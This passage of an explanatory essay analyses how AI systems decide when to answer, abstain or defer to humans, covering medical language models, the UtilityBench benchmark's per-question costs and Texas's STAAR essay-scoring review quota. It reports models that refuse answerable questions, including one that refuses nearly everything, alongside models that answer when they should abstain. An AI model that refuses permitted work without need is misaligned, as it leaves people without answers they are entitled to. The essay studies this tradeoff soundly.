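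*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) uses decision curves for a similar purpose, to evaluate a model that sends suspicious cell samples to an expert. The researchers decided in advance to look at thresholds from 5% to 30%. This leaves open a wide range of exchange rates, from 19 down to about 2.3 unnecessary referrals per missed cancer.

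### Medical language models that defer or abstain

Three groups have tested deferral or abstention in medical language models without stating an exchange rate.

*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) describes a system that reads radiology reports and defers uncertain cases to a human. The main dataset has 100 reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. For each report, a small open model estimates whether three kinds of narrowing are present at each of six levels of the spine, which makes 1,800 questions. The answer to about 95% of them is no. The model's output includes a probability, and a separate classifier computes another from the model's internal activations. The system defers the cases whose probability is closest to 50% and gives the human the best reason for and against the diagnosis.

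In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 most uncertain cases, about 5% of the test set. Participants whose answers differed from the model's saw its guidance and could change their answers. All 20 became more accurate. Some of the gain may have come from the chance to reconsider, or just from learning that the model's answer was different.

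Strong and colleagues say that the threshold depends on "operational constraints and/or risk appetite". For the pilot they set it by choosing 30 cases, so it reflects a workload rather than a judgment about harm. Their ranking also implicitly treats a missed disorder and a false alarm as equally bad. It gives a case with a 10% chance of narrowing the same priority for review as one with a 90% chance, because both are equally far from 50%. If the system answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, an error would be a missed disorder in the first case and a false alarm in the second. A clinician who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would want to check the first case long before the second.

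In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain when a medical exam question lacks essential information. They took about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, had GPT-4.1-mini remove the most important clue from each, and added an option to abstain. Adding that option increased the models' uncertainty more than removing the clue did.

Human annotators then judged 49 of the altered questions and considered abstention appropriate in 38. The tested Qwen models abstained on only five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. The medical model in Reinforced Hesitation failed in the opposite way, refusing nearly everything at a penalty of 10.

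The prompt specified no penalty. It included a statement that one option was correct and an instruction to "make your best effort", which if anything suggests a penalty of zero. The annotators instead judged whether a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order tests. Net benefit can show how much the missing exchange rate matters. Abstaining on all 49 questions would have added 33 appropriate abstentions and nine needless ones, so the models did better than constant abstention only if a needless abstention is more than 3.7 times as bad as a missed one. Few clinicians would weigh the two errors that way, at least for questions that lack an essential fact.

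*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses clinical notes on children with epilepsy in Uganda to predict which drugs the treating doctor prescribed. General models tend to follow Western prescribing habits, so the researchers had the system learn local practice from 50 patients. One copy of a language model proposes three prescriptions, a second compares them with the doctor's actual prescription and writes down a lesson, and a third adds recurring lessons to the instructions, without changing the model's parameters.

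This process produces a series of instructions, and the system uses the five best together. Its confidence in a prescription depends on how many of the five produce it and how high it ranks in their results. For one group of patients, the system's first choice matched the doctor's prescription in 70% of all visits, 90% of the half in which it was most confident and 96% of the top quarter. For a second group, whose data were collected independently, the figures were 75%, 95% and 99%.

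Rajesh and colleagues chose these cutoffs on held-out data to illustrate the tradeoff, and suggest that each clinic set its own based on how many cases its specialists can review. They don't assign a penalty to a wrong prescription, but a rule based on capacity still implies an exchange rate, which differs between the two groups. Suppose specialists review the half of visits where the system is less confident. The system then handles the other half alone, including the second most confident quarter. In that quarter, the first group has about five matching prescriptions for each mismatch, and the second has about ten. A clinician willing to check up to seven sound prescriptions to catch one bad one should therefore send that quarter to specialists for the first group but not for the second.

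The stated confidence needs checking too. In the first group, only about three quarters of the predictions made with 85% to 90% confidence matched the doctor's choice.

A mismatch isn't necessarily an error. The doctor may have prescribed what the pharmacy had in stock, and another drug might have worked as well or better. Rajesh and colleagues say that the system isn't ready to prescribe alone and that a clinician should oversee every recommendation.

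### Whose exchange rate?

Patients and clinicians can disagree widely about how many false alarms to accept for one more correct diagnosis. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 professionals to choose between two scans for bowel cancer. One scan would find an additional cancer in every 5,000 people but cause more false alarms. The researchers varied the number of false alarms to find the most each participant would accept. The median patient accepted 4,250 false alarms for one more cancer found, and the median professional accepted 1,250. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the figures were 22 and 6.

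With the rates for polyps, patients would defer seven of the eight cases in the example and professionals would defer five. With the rates for cancer, both groups would defer all eight.

The patients' figure for cancer is hard to take literally. It was the highest number offered, and 27 of the 72 patients would accept any number of false alarms to find one more cancer. Participants had learned that a false alarm leads to a colonoscopy, which perforates the bowel in one case in 500. At that rate, 4,250 colonoscopies would cause about eight perforations to find one cancer. The researchers showed more slides about the harms to participants who accepted even the highest number, and about a third of them then changed their minds, so the answers depend partly on how vividly people imagine each harm.

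Exchange rates also depend on the format of the question. Patients accepted an 85-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate for cancer and a 55-point rise for polyps. These rises are not very different, but the exchange rates differ by a factor of almost 200, mainly because the experiment assumed that one person in 500 had cancer and one in four had polyps.

Members of the same group disagree as well. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* (2024) describes a US survey in which 80% of respondents would accept 100 false alarms for each life saved, 63% would accept 500 and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. In Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues' *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (2018), 313 Dutch family doctors said how many unnecessary hospital referrals they would accept for each patient with an acute heart problem. Only 26% chose the most common answer, 10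 to 25, while 21% said 5 to 10 and 19% said 25 to 50.

The same doctors also named an acceptable rate of missed heart problems, and most chose a figure between 0.1% and 1%. Harskamp and colleagues point out that doctors relying on their own judgment can't meet both limits. To miss fewer than 1%, they would have to refer nearly everyone, while a limit of 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals means missing 1% to 5%. An acceptable miss rate is a poor substitute for an exchange rate because it doesn't measure what the doctor would give up to achieve it.

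Another method derives the exchange rate from regret. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (2010), a doctor rates from 0 to 100 how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment and giving an unnecessary one. The exchange rate is the ratio of the first rating to the second. Ratings of 90 and 10 give a ratio of nine and a threshold of 10%. This method is quick, but the ratio is sensitive to the smaller rating. If the doctor says 5 instead of 10, the ratio doubles to 18.

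One could instead infer the exchange rate from what doctors do. *What is your biopsy threshold in symptomatic clinic* (Gray, Porter and Steel, 2013) compared six people who performed biopsies in one English breast clinic. Their ratios of benign to malignant results varied widely, but the rates at which they found cancers did not differ significantly. Those with a higher share of benign results may have cared more about missing a cancer, or they may have been worse at telling which lumps were suspicious. We can't tell which from their behavior alone.

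Leaving the exchange rate entirely to clinicians also has a drawback, because they spend the time when a system defers, but patients are harmed when it makes a mistake. A clinician with a full schedule may sincerely name a lower rate than patients would.

### When deferral does harm

Deferral may not be a safe default, because a patient whose case goes to a clinician could wait for days or never receive care.

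Net benefit can include the harm of a delay when that harm is the same for everyone. Suppose a wrong answer does 100 units of harm, and deferring always prevents that harm but makes the patient wait, which does 10. Deferring a sound answer adds 10 units of harm and deferring a wrong one prevents a net 90, so the exchange rate is nine. If the wait does 5 units of harm, the rate is 19, and if it does 20, the rate is four. The three clinicians in the table above could agree exactly on how bad an error is and differ only because their patients wait for different lengths of time. A clinic with a long queue therefore shouldn't copy the exchange rate of a clinic with a short one.

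As with costs in dollars, a less reliable reviewer lowers the confidence threshold. Vickers and colleagues similarly note that a more effective drug justifies treating patients at lower risk. If the reviewer corrects only half of the wrong answers and the wait still does 10 units of harm, deferring a wrong answer saves 40 units instead of 90. The exchange rate falls from nine to four, and the system should defer three of the eight cases instead of five.

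Such failures are realistic. In *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* (2007), 37% of 106 clinicians reported seeing at least one patient with a missed test result in the previous two weeks. A deferred case can also sit unread in an inbox. Clinicians who do see the patient make mistakes too. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) estimates that a potential diagnostic error preceded 3.2% of emergency hospital admissions for ten serious conditions among older Americans. It also warns that extra tests can cause pain, anxiety and allergic reactions.

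A single exchange rate does not work when waiting is much worse for some patients than for others. If a delay does 50 units of harm to an urgent patient, the system should answer unless it is more likely to be wrong than right. If it deferred whenever its chance of error exceeded 10%, it would defer many urgent cases it should answer. A clinic could set separate thresholds for urgent and routine cases, but it would have to elicit an exchange rate for each.

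Queues are harder to include, because each deferral can lengthen the wait for everyone else. Suppose each waiting patient suffers 10 units of harm if three of the eight are waiting, but 20 if five are. Deferring five cases causes 100 units of harm through waiting and leaves 15 from expected errors, for a total of 115. Deferring three causes 30 and leaves 50, for a total of 80. A clinician who named a rate of nine with the shorter wait in mind would defer five and make patients worse off. Net benefit adds up the cases one by one with a fixed weight, so it misses this effect.

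Vickers and colleagues do allow for one additional burden, called "test harm". The researcher asks how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case of disease. If the answer is 100, the researcher subtracts 1/100 from the net benefit. This subtraction works for a burden on every patient, such as giving a blood sample that the model needs, but not for a delay that affects only the deferred cases.

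*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a fee for each consultation to the penalty for the expert's errors. The fee corresponds to the review cost and could include the harm of waiting, but it is the same for every case that goes to that expert, so it doesn't capture urgency or the length of the queue.

Deferring to a second model largely avoids the wait. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small model that classifies treatment outcomes from hospital records passed 16.8% of cases to GPT-5-nano. The pair scored 0.980 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.887 for the small model alone and 0.967 for GPT-5-nano alone. But the second model's mistakes would reach the patient unless someone checked its answers.

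When the system defers, there may also be no specialist to take the case. Rajesh and colleagues note that in many poorer countries general clinicians provide most epilepsy care because specialists are scarce. If nobody can review a deferred case, the system's suggestion should be compared with what the general clinician would prescribe without it. An exchange rate that assumes specialist review would then lead the system to withhold too many useful suggestions.

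## UtilityBench, with a separate cost for each question

A single penalty for wrong answers works badly when one assistant handles both drug doses and algebra homework. A penalty high enough for drug doses makes the assistant withhold many harmless algebra answers, while one low enough for algebra lets it give doses that a person should have checked.

Suppose that in the eight-case example the case at 0.92 confidence is a question about a dose, where an error carries a penalty of 19, and the case at 0.60 is an algebra question, where the penalty is 1. The penalty for the other six is 3. The threshold for answering is 19/20 = 0.95 for the dose question and 1/2 = 0.50 for the algebra question, so the system should defer the dose question, even though it is 92% sure of its answer, and answer the algebra question at 60%. The table compares this policy with one that uses a flat penalty of 3, scoring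 both with the separate penalties.

| Policy | Cases answered | Expected errors | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty of 3 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.72 |
| Separate costs | 0.98, 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.82 | 2.52 |

The second policy gets a better score even though it makes more errors. No single confidence threshold can match it, because any threshold low enough to allow an answer in the case at 0.60 also allows one in the case at 0.92. The best score a single threshold can reach is 1.72.

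Sometimes the cost of each error is already on record. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) gives the example of a $50 fraud investigation, which makes no sense for a $5 transaction however unsure the classifier is. A question about a dose comes with no such figure, so someone has to supply one, most simply by setting a few levels by hand. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) gives a weight of 3 to errors about bleeding, airways and breathing, 2 to errors about intravenous access or preventing hypothermia, and 1 to errors about documentation. These weights are easy to check, but they make three documentation errors count as much as one error about bleeding.

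In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a separate error penalty for each of 15,000 questions. Half have a known answer and come from 17 existing datasets on subjects such as medicine, law, coding and math. The other half should not get a direct answer, because they lack essential information or rest on a false premise.

### Four outcomes and a charge for refusing

The utility function has four outcomes. Lei and colleagues use "refusal" to mean any abstention, including a request for missing information or a correction of a false premise.

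| Response | Question has an answer | Question should be refused |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | −L | −L |
| Refusal | −2 | +1 |

L varies from question to question, but the penalty for a needless refusal, C_R, is always 2. It represents the work of whoever the user turns to next, such as customer support, whose limited capacity effectively puts a penalty on each refusal.

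If a question has an answer and the system's answer is correct with probability p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L and refusing is worth −C_R. The system should answer when

p ≥ (L − C_R)/(1 + L).

A charge of 2 lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0/3 = 0 for L = 2, and from 0.95 to 18/21 = 0.86 for L = 20.

The charge for refusing greatly reduces the effective penalty for a wrong answer. Compared with refusing, a correct answer gains 3 and a wrong one loses L − 2, so a cost of L is equivalent to an error penalty of (L − 2)/3 in a scheme where abstaining earns 0. A cost of 20 becomes a penalty of 6, and a cost of 2 becomes a penalty of 0. The median cost in UtilityBench is exactly 2, so for about half the questions, a system that knows the question has an answer should always guess. Kalai and colleagues criticized this incentive in ordinary benchmarks. For example, one question describes two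 cocktails and asks what kind of drink they are. A wrong answer costs 1.07 and a refusal costs 2, so even a random guess beats "I cannot answer". In the eight-case example, the charge makes it best to answer all eight cases, including the dose at 0.92, whose threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

Because some questions should be refused, the system again has a reason to be cautious. Let a be the probability that a question has an answer, and P the overall probability that the system's answer is correct. With a charge of 2, answering has a higher expected utility than refusing when P exceeds 1 − 3a/(1 + L). At L = 20, a system should refuse unless it is at least 87.5% sure that the question has an answer, even if it would certainly know that answer. At L = 2, the figure is 50%.

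### How language models set the costs

People are inconsistent when they rate things on a numerical scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowd workers to rate how positive various English terms were, and when a worker rated the same term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time. Best-worst scaling avoids numerical ratings by showing a judge four items and asking for the two extremes. If the judge picks A as the worst and D as the mildest, then A is worse than B, C and D, and B and C are worse than D. The two choices rank five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

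Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected the same number of judgments with best-worst scaling and with ratings, split each set in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

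Lei and colleagues used language models as judges. They made 18,750 sets of four questions, so each question appeared in five sets on average. The judges had to pick the questions in each set where a definite but wrong answer would do the most and the least harm if an ordinary adult relied on it. Two models judged each set. If they disagreed, a third was added, and if there was still no majority, two costlier models were added.

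A Bradley-Terry model then turned the choices into scores. It gives each question a score η (eta) and assumes that the odds of a judge calling question i worse than question j are e^(η_i − η_j). Fitting finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The scores can therefore rank two questions that were never compared directly, because both were compared with some of the same questions.

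The last step maps scores to costs:

L_i = 2 × e^(η_i − median η).

If judges would call a question worse than the median question four times out of five, the odds are 4 to 1 and its cost is 8. The costs range from 0.07 to 104.7 and average 5.12.

To check the costs, 25 master's and doctoral students judged sets drawn from 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. Some of that correlation could arise just because both students and models rank medical questions above trivia, so Lei and colleagues shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source. None of 9,999 shuffles gave a correlation as high as 0.71, so the two rankings also agree to some extent on questions from the same source. But the test doesn't show how closely they agree on those questions, and a correlation of rankings doesn't show whether one error is twice or fifty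 times as bad as another.

Individual costs can look odd. A wrong definition of hearsay has a cost of 4.77, which is higher than the 4.41 for picking one of two women when a question asks which is a prostitute and gives no evidence about either.

### UtilityAUC

The benchmark's main score, UtilityAUC, also measures how well a model can identify which of its responses are worth giving. To compute it, one ranks the responses by a score such as the model's confidence, keeps the highest-ranked ones, replaces the rest with refusals and calculates the average utility. Repeating this for every possible number of kept responses, from none to all, gives a curve. UtilityAUC is the area under this curve, rescaled so that the worst possible system gets 0 and the best gets 1. The costs stay fixed throughout, whereas the EURO metric varies the penalty.

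Suppose a system answers two questions, one correctly and one incorrectly, and both questions have an answer and a cost of 20. If the system is more confident in the correct answer, the average utility is −2 with no responses kept, −0.5 with one and −9.5 with both. The area under this curve is −3.125. The best possible area is −0.5 and the worst is −11, so UtilityAUC is 0.75. If the system is more confident in the wrong answer, the average utility with one response kept falls to −11 and UtilityAUC falls to 0.25, though the answers are the same. Refusing both questions would give a UtilityAUC of 0.86.

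The main comparison of 20 models doesn't use this feature. Lei and colleagues couldn't get internal confidence estimates for most of the models, and asking a model to state its confidence can change how it answers. So they gave every answer a confidence score of 1 and every refusal a score of 0, and averaged over ties. Because all of a model's answers tie, the results depend on how many questions it answers and how much utility those answers add, but not on whether it could tell its safe answers from its dangerous ones.

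In a separate test on 3,000 questions, they did rank responses by stated confidence, which raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07 for all five models tested. The best ranking is by expected utility, because confidence alone ignores the costs. Expected utility puts the algebra answer, with a confidence of 0.60, ahead of the dose answer, with a confidence of 0.92.

### Results for 20 models

The prompt told the models to answer only if the information was sufficient and they were confident, and otherwise to write "I cannot answer". It didn't mention the costs or the refusal charge, so the results show how well each model's habits happen to suit this utility function. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. These are seven of the models:

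| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct refusals | Share of all questions answered | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 42.7% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 51.9% | 0.813 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% | 0.779 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 47.5% | 0.757 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 53.2% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 67.4% | 0.730 |
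| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 0.635 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of the 20 models but came fourteenth on UtilityAUC. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash came first, although its accuracy was 13 percentage points lower. One question asks for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands, without giving a diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol chose propranolol, a common drug for tremor, and lost 14.56 points. Gemini refused to answer and earned one. But Gemini also refused to define hearsay or to identify the two drinks as cocktails.

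Lei and colleagues find that GPT-5.6 Sol does well in subjects where the penalty for an error is low and worse where it is high. Neither model seems to adjust to the stakes. Losses from needless refusals stayed about the same as the average penalty for an error rose, which suggests that each model is about as willing to answer a legal question as a trivia question.

Gemini would still have the higher average utility if every error had the same cost, as long as that cost was above about 0.66 and the refusal charge stayed at 2. Per 100 questions, Gemini gave 12 wrong answers and 11 needless refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 30 wrong answers and one needless refusal. Most of Gemini's lead comes from the questions that should be refused, of which GPT-5.6 Sol answered 38% and Gemini 8%. On the answerable questions alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would be ahead unless errors cost more than about 7.9 on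 average, so a company whose users nearly always ask complete questions might reasonably prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

The scale also makes cautious systems look better than they are. A system that refused all 15,000 questions would have an average utility of −0.5, since half the refusals earn 1 and half lose 2. The best possible area is 0.625, and the average cost of 5.12 implies that the worst is −2.81 or lower. Refusing everything would therefore score at least 0.67, more than GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing Gemini's 0.82 with 0.67 rather than with 0 gives a better idea of how much its answers are worth.

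### Reasoning, prompts and the size of the charge

Lei and colleagues tested how longer reasoning affects these decisions by switching it on for four models. The table shows the change for each model, using the highest of three reasoning settings for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct refusals | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61% → 77% | 79% → 63% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
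| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58% → 76% | 86% → 68% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 68% → 75% | 85% → 76% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% → 74% | 82% → 58% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

All four solved more of the answerable questions but also answered more questions that they should have refused. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly gained utility, although accuracy alone would show a large improvement in every row.

Telling models to think about the consequences didn't reliably help either. Given only the question, the four models in this test scored between 0.61 and 0.66, less than they would have scored by refusing every question. The standard instruction to answer only when confident raised their scores to between 0.70 and 0.77. An instruction to assess the consequences of an error first, and to be more cautious when they are serious, worked better than the standard one for DeepSeek V4 Flash but worse for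 the other three. Lei and colleagues suggest that models struggle to judge the cost of an error from one question in isolation. If so, a developer who wants the stakes to affect the policy should work out the cost separately.

Lei and colleagues rescored the same responses with refusal charges from 0 to 64. The ranking of models hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, began to shift noticeably at 8, and changed a great deal from 16 onward. Higher charges favor models that answer more over cautious ones. If every error had the average cost of 5.12, GPT-5.6 Sol would overtake Gemini 3.6 Flash on average utility at a charge of about 10.

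But the test changes the cost of refusing for all questions at once, although a refusal, like a long wait for a clinician, can harm some people much more than others. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 29 physicians rated how much harm would follow from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions in 100 real consultations. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37 of the 100 cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in AI systems' advice. A refusal isn't quite the same as doing nothing, since another doctor may step in. Still, it is strange to let the cost of an error vary more than a thousandfold while fixing the cost of a refusal at 2, whether the question is about sepsis or cocktails. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that neither cost is constant in real use.

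### Do the costs measure harm?

The comparisons give an order and, through the Bradley-Terry model, relative distances. Converting these into costs requires two more choices, the exponential formula and the median of 2. Lei and colleagues argue that the formula is the natural choice because e^(η_i − η_j) is already a ratio of worth in the model, and the formula keeps that ratio without adding a parameter. They justify the median with prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices in which people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain.

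A problem with the first defense is that the ratio measures how often judges pick one question over another, not how much worse the error is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make this objection to the Bradley-Terry scores used to train language models. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model scores the two improvements as equally large. In UtilityBench, an error that judges always consider slightly worse than the median could likewise get a higher cost than one that most judges consider catastrophic and a few consider trivial. Less consistent judges would also pull all the costs closer together, even if they agreed on the order.

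The spacing of the costs affects how confident the system must be to answer. A question with ten times the median cost has a cost of 20 and a threshold of 0.86. Squaring every ratio to the median would preserve the order of the questions but raise this question's cost to 200 and its threshold to 0.985. Taking square roots would instead lower the cost to 6.3 and the threshold to 0.59. The median cost matters as much. If it were 10 instead of 2, the threshold for the median question would be 0.73 instead of 0. Prospect theory can't determine the median cost, because it compares losses and gains of the same size, and a typical wrong answer may not do as much harm as a right one does good.

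A related experiment suggests that the spacing matters more for how many questions a system should answer than for which system is best. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) sorts questions about medical images into three levels of harm and compares weights of 1, 2 and 4 with weights of 1, 3 and 9. The ranking of confidence estimators was almost the same under both. But on one dataset, the steeper weights cut the coverage attainable at a 20% error rate to roughly half its level under equal weights. A rough scale is therefore probably good enough for comparing models, but not for setting thresholds.

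Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, which directly measures how much better they consider one than the other. They collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and labelers reported that naming a price made each judgment only 6% to 10% slower. No money changed hands, so the figures may not match what people would actually pay. But a few hundred such prices for errors in UtilityBench would show whether an error with a cost of 20 seems ten times as bad to people as one with a cost of 2.

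A second objection is that the seven judges are language models, and six of them are also among the 20 models being compared. Outright favoritism is unlikely, because the judges saw the questions but not the responses, and the top three models all come from Google, which had no model among the judges. Lei and colleagues respond that they used several model families so that the quirks of one would matter less, and that agreement with the students rose as they pooled more judgments. But pooling doesn't remove a bias that the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 students and several older models to rate image descriptions that each contained a single mistake. These students rated a wrong clothing color as much worse than a wrong age, while the ratings from GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models showed no significant difference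 between the two mistakes.

Comparisons protect against a judge's tendency to exaggerate every harm equally, because the judge will still pick the same worst and mildest of four. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) found that model judges rated errors too severely more often than people did, though several of the study's planned checks failed.

The hardest problem is that the harm depends on who is asking, and the question doesn't include that information. A medical student who gets the tremor question wrong loses a mark, while a patient might take the wrong drug or might mention it to a pharmacist who catches the mistake. Lei and colleagues accept that no benchmark can specify this whole chain of events. They argue that imagining the same ordinary adult each time at least makes the judgments comparable, and that near-perfect agreement would require a much fuller description of the setting.

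That is a fair defense of using the costs to compare models, but they don't suit a real service, whose users are not average adults and whose questions aren't among the 15,000. A clinic could still use the method. Its staff could compare errors in sets of four with their own patients in mind, including a few errors whose cost they have already agreed on to set the scale.

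## Essay scoring in Texas, with a fixed share for human readers

An organization that can't agree on how bad an error is can still decide how many cases its staff will check. Texas did this with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), the tests that its public school students take every year from third grade. Since December 2023, a scoring engine has graded written answers in English first, and humans have then read at least 25% of them. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) specifies this share but not how bad a wrong score is.

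Texas automated the grading of written answers after a new law capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of the points. The 2024 tests contained about 15.8 million written answers, which had to be graded within 21 days, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' ruling in a lawsuit over school ratings, *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). Officials estimated that grading everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. They later told The Austin Chronicle that the net savings from 2023 to 2024 were about $9.8 million.

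The scores matter more to schools than to most students. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that a low score does not affect the grades or progress of students in grades 3 to 8, though many high school students use their scores to meet a graduation requirement. The scores largely determine the A–F ratings of schools and districts. If a school gets failing ratings five years in a row, the state must close it or replace the district's elected board.

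### How an answer reaches a human

The engine learns to grade each question from about 3,000 answers that humans have already scored. For each new answer, it predicts the score a human would give, and a separate model estimates how likely that prediction is to be right. The system sends an answer to a human reader if its confidence in the predicted score is in the lowest tenth, if a "condition code" marks the answer as unusual (for example, because it uses many unfamiliar words), or if the answer belongs to a random sample of about 10%. The reader doesn't see the engine's score, and the reader's score is final.

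Some unusual answers never reach a human. The engine automatically gives a zero to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, and essays copied mostly from the test. About 10% of essays received a zero this way in spring 2024.

That spring, the system graded 9.69 million reading and writing answers, and humans read 28.2% of them, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Humans read 16.4% of all answers because of low confidence, 9.6% as a random sample and 2.3% because of condition codes. The low-confidence share exceeded 10% because the agency retrained the engine on that spring's answers, and an answer went to a human if either version put it in the lowest tenth for confidence.

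The agency considered using only the retrained version to choose which answers to send to human readers. By the figures above, this would have cut the human share to about 22%. To get back to 25%, the study suggests raising the confidence threshold or enlarging the random sample. The threshold therefore serves to fill the quota. If it were based on the harm of a wrong score, a shortfall in reviews would be no reason to change it.

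Some of the human readings that count toward the quota change very few scores. Expert readers checked about 65,000 answers with unfamiliar vocabulary and, for each question, gave at least 97% of them a zero. The agency says it may stop sending such answers to humans.

### How often the engine and humans agree

The study compares the engine's score with the human score, and compares two humans with each other where both read the same answer. These are the rates of exact agreement on short answers, which are worth one or two points:

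| Answers | Engine and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low confidence | 72.5% | 78.9% |

On typical answers, the engine matches a human slightly more often than another human does. The comparison favors the engine a little, because an expert settles the score when two readers differ. On low-confidence answers, humans agree with each other more often than with the engine, so the confidence estimates identify answers where a human reader is more useful.

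Essays are harder to grade consistently. Their reported scores go up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for spelling and grammar. In the random sample, the engine matched the human score for ideas on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade level, and differed by two or more points on 7% to 13%. Among low-confidence essays, it matched the human score on 33% to 50%.

### The price implied by a quota

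A quota sets how many cases to review and also implies how bad an error is. In the eight-case example, a quota of 25% allows two reviews. Reviewing the cases at 0.60 and 0.40 prevents the most errors, leaving 0.80 expected errors if the human is always right.

Any confidence threshold between 0.60 and 0.70 gives the same policy, so the quota implies an error penalty between 1.5 and 2.33. A penalty of 9 would require five reviews, and a penalty of 1 would require only one.

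Economists call the value of relaxing a limit slightly its shadow price. Here, a third review would go to the case at 0.70 and prevent 0.30 expected errors, while the second, at 0.60, prevented 0.40. If a review costs $8, paying for the second but not a third implies that an error costs between $20 and about $27.

This implied price depends on how difficult the cases are, even if the harm from an error stays the same. The table shows the 25% quota applied to the original eight cases and to two invented sets.

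| Probabilities of a correct answer | Cases reviewed | Expected errors left | Implied penalty L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.5 to 2.33 |
| Harder: 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30 | 1.65 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Easier: 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.16 | 11.5 to 19 |

When the answers get harder, the expected errors double and the implied penalty falls by more than half. With a fixed penalty of 2, the system would instead send none of the easier cases to a human and four of the harder ones, leaving 0.75 expected errors among the harder cases. The quota keeps the budget predictable, which matters to an agency that has to hire readers months ahead, but it lets the number of errors vary. With a target for the error rate, the budget would vary instead.

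Within a single Texas test season, the confidence cutoff is a percentile, so the system sends the least confident tenth of the answers to each question to a human, however reliable the engine is on that question. On a ninth-grade question that asked students to rewrite sentences, the engine matched the human score on 95.1% of these low-confidence answers. On a seventh-grade reading question, it matched on 55.7%. Human readings therefore changed about 5% of the low-confidence scores on the first question and 44% on the second, so the state paid for about nine times as many readings per changed score on the first. A single probability threshold for all questions would have moved readers from the ninth-grade question to the seventh-grade one.

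### What the Texas quota implies in dollars

The official figures allow a rough estimate of what Texas pays for each score that a human reader changes. Avoiding human grading for 75% of 15.8 million answers saves $15 million to $20 million, or about $1.27 to $1.69 per answer. If a reading costs $1.50 and changes the score on 27.5% of low-confidence short answers, the state pays about $5.50 per changed score.

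The agreement rates also imply that a human would have changed the scores of roughly 10% of the short answers that only the engine graded. Having humans read all the engine-only answers would cost about $15 per changed score. The quota therefore makes sense if correcting a short answer's score is worth between $5.50 and $15. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because the average cost of $1.50 includes essays, which take longer and usually have two readers.

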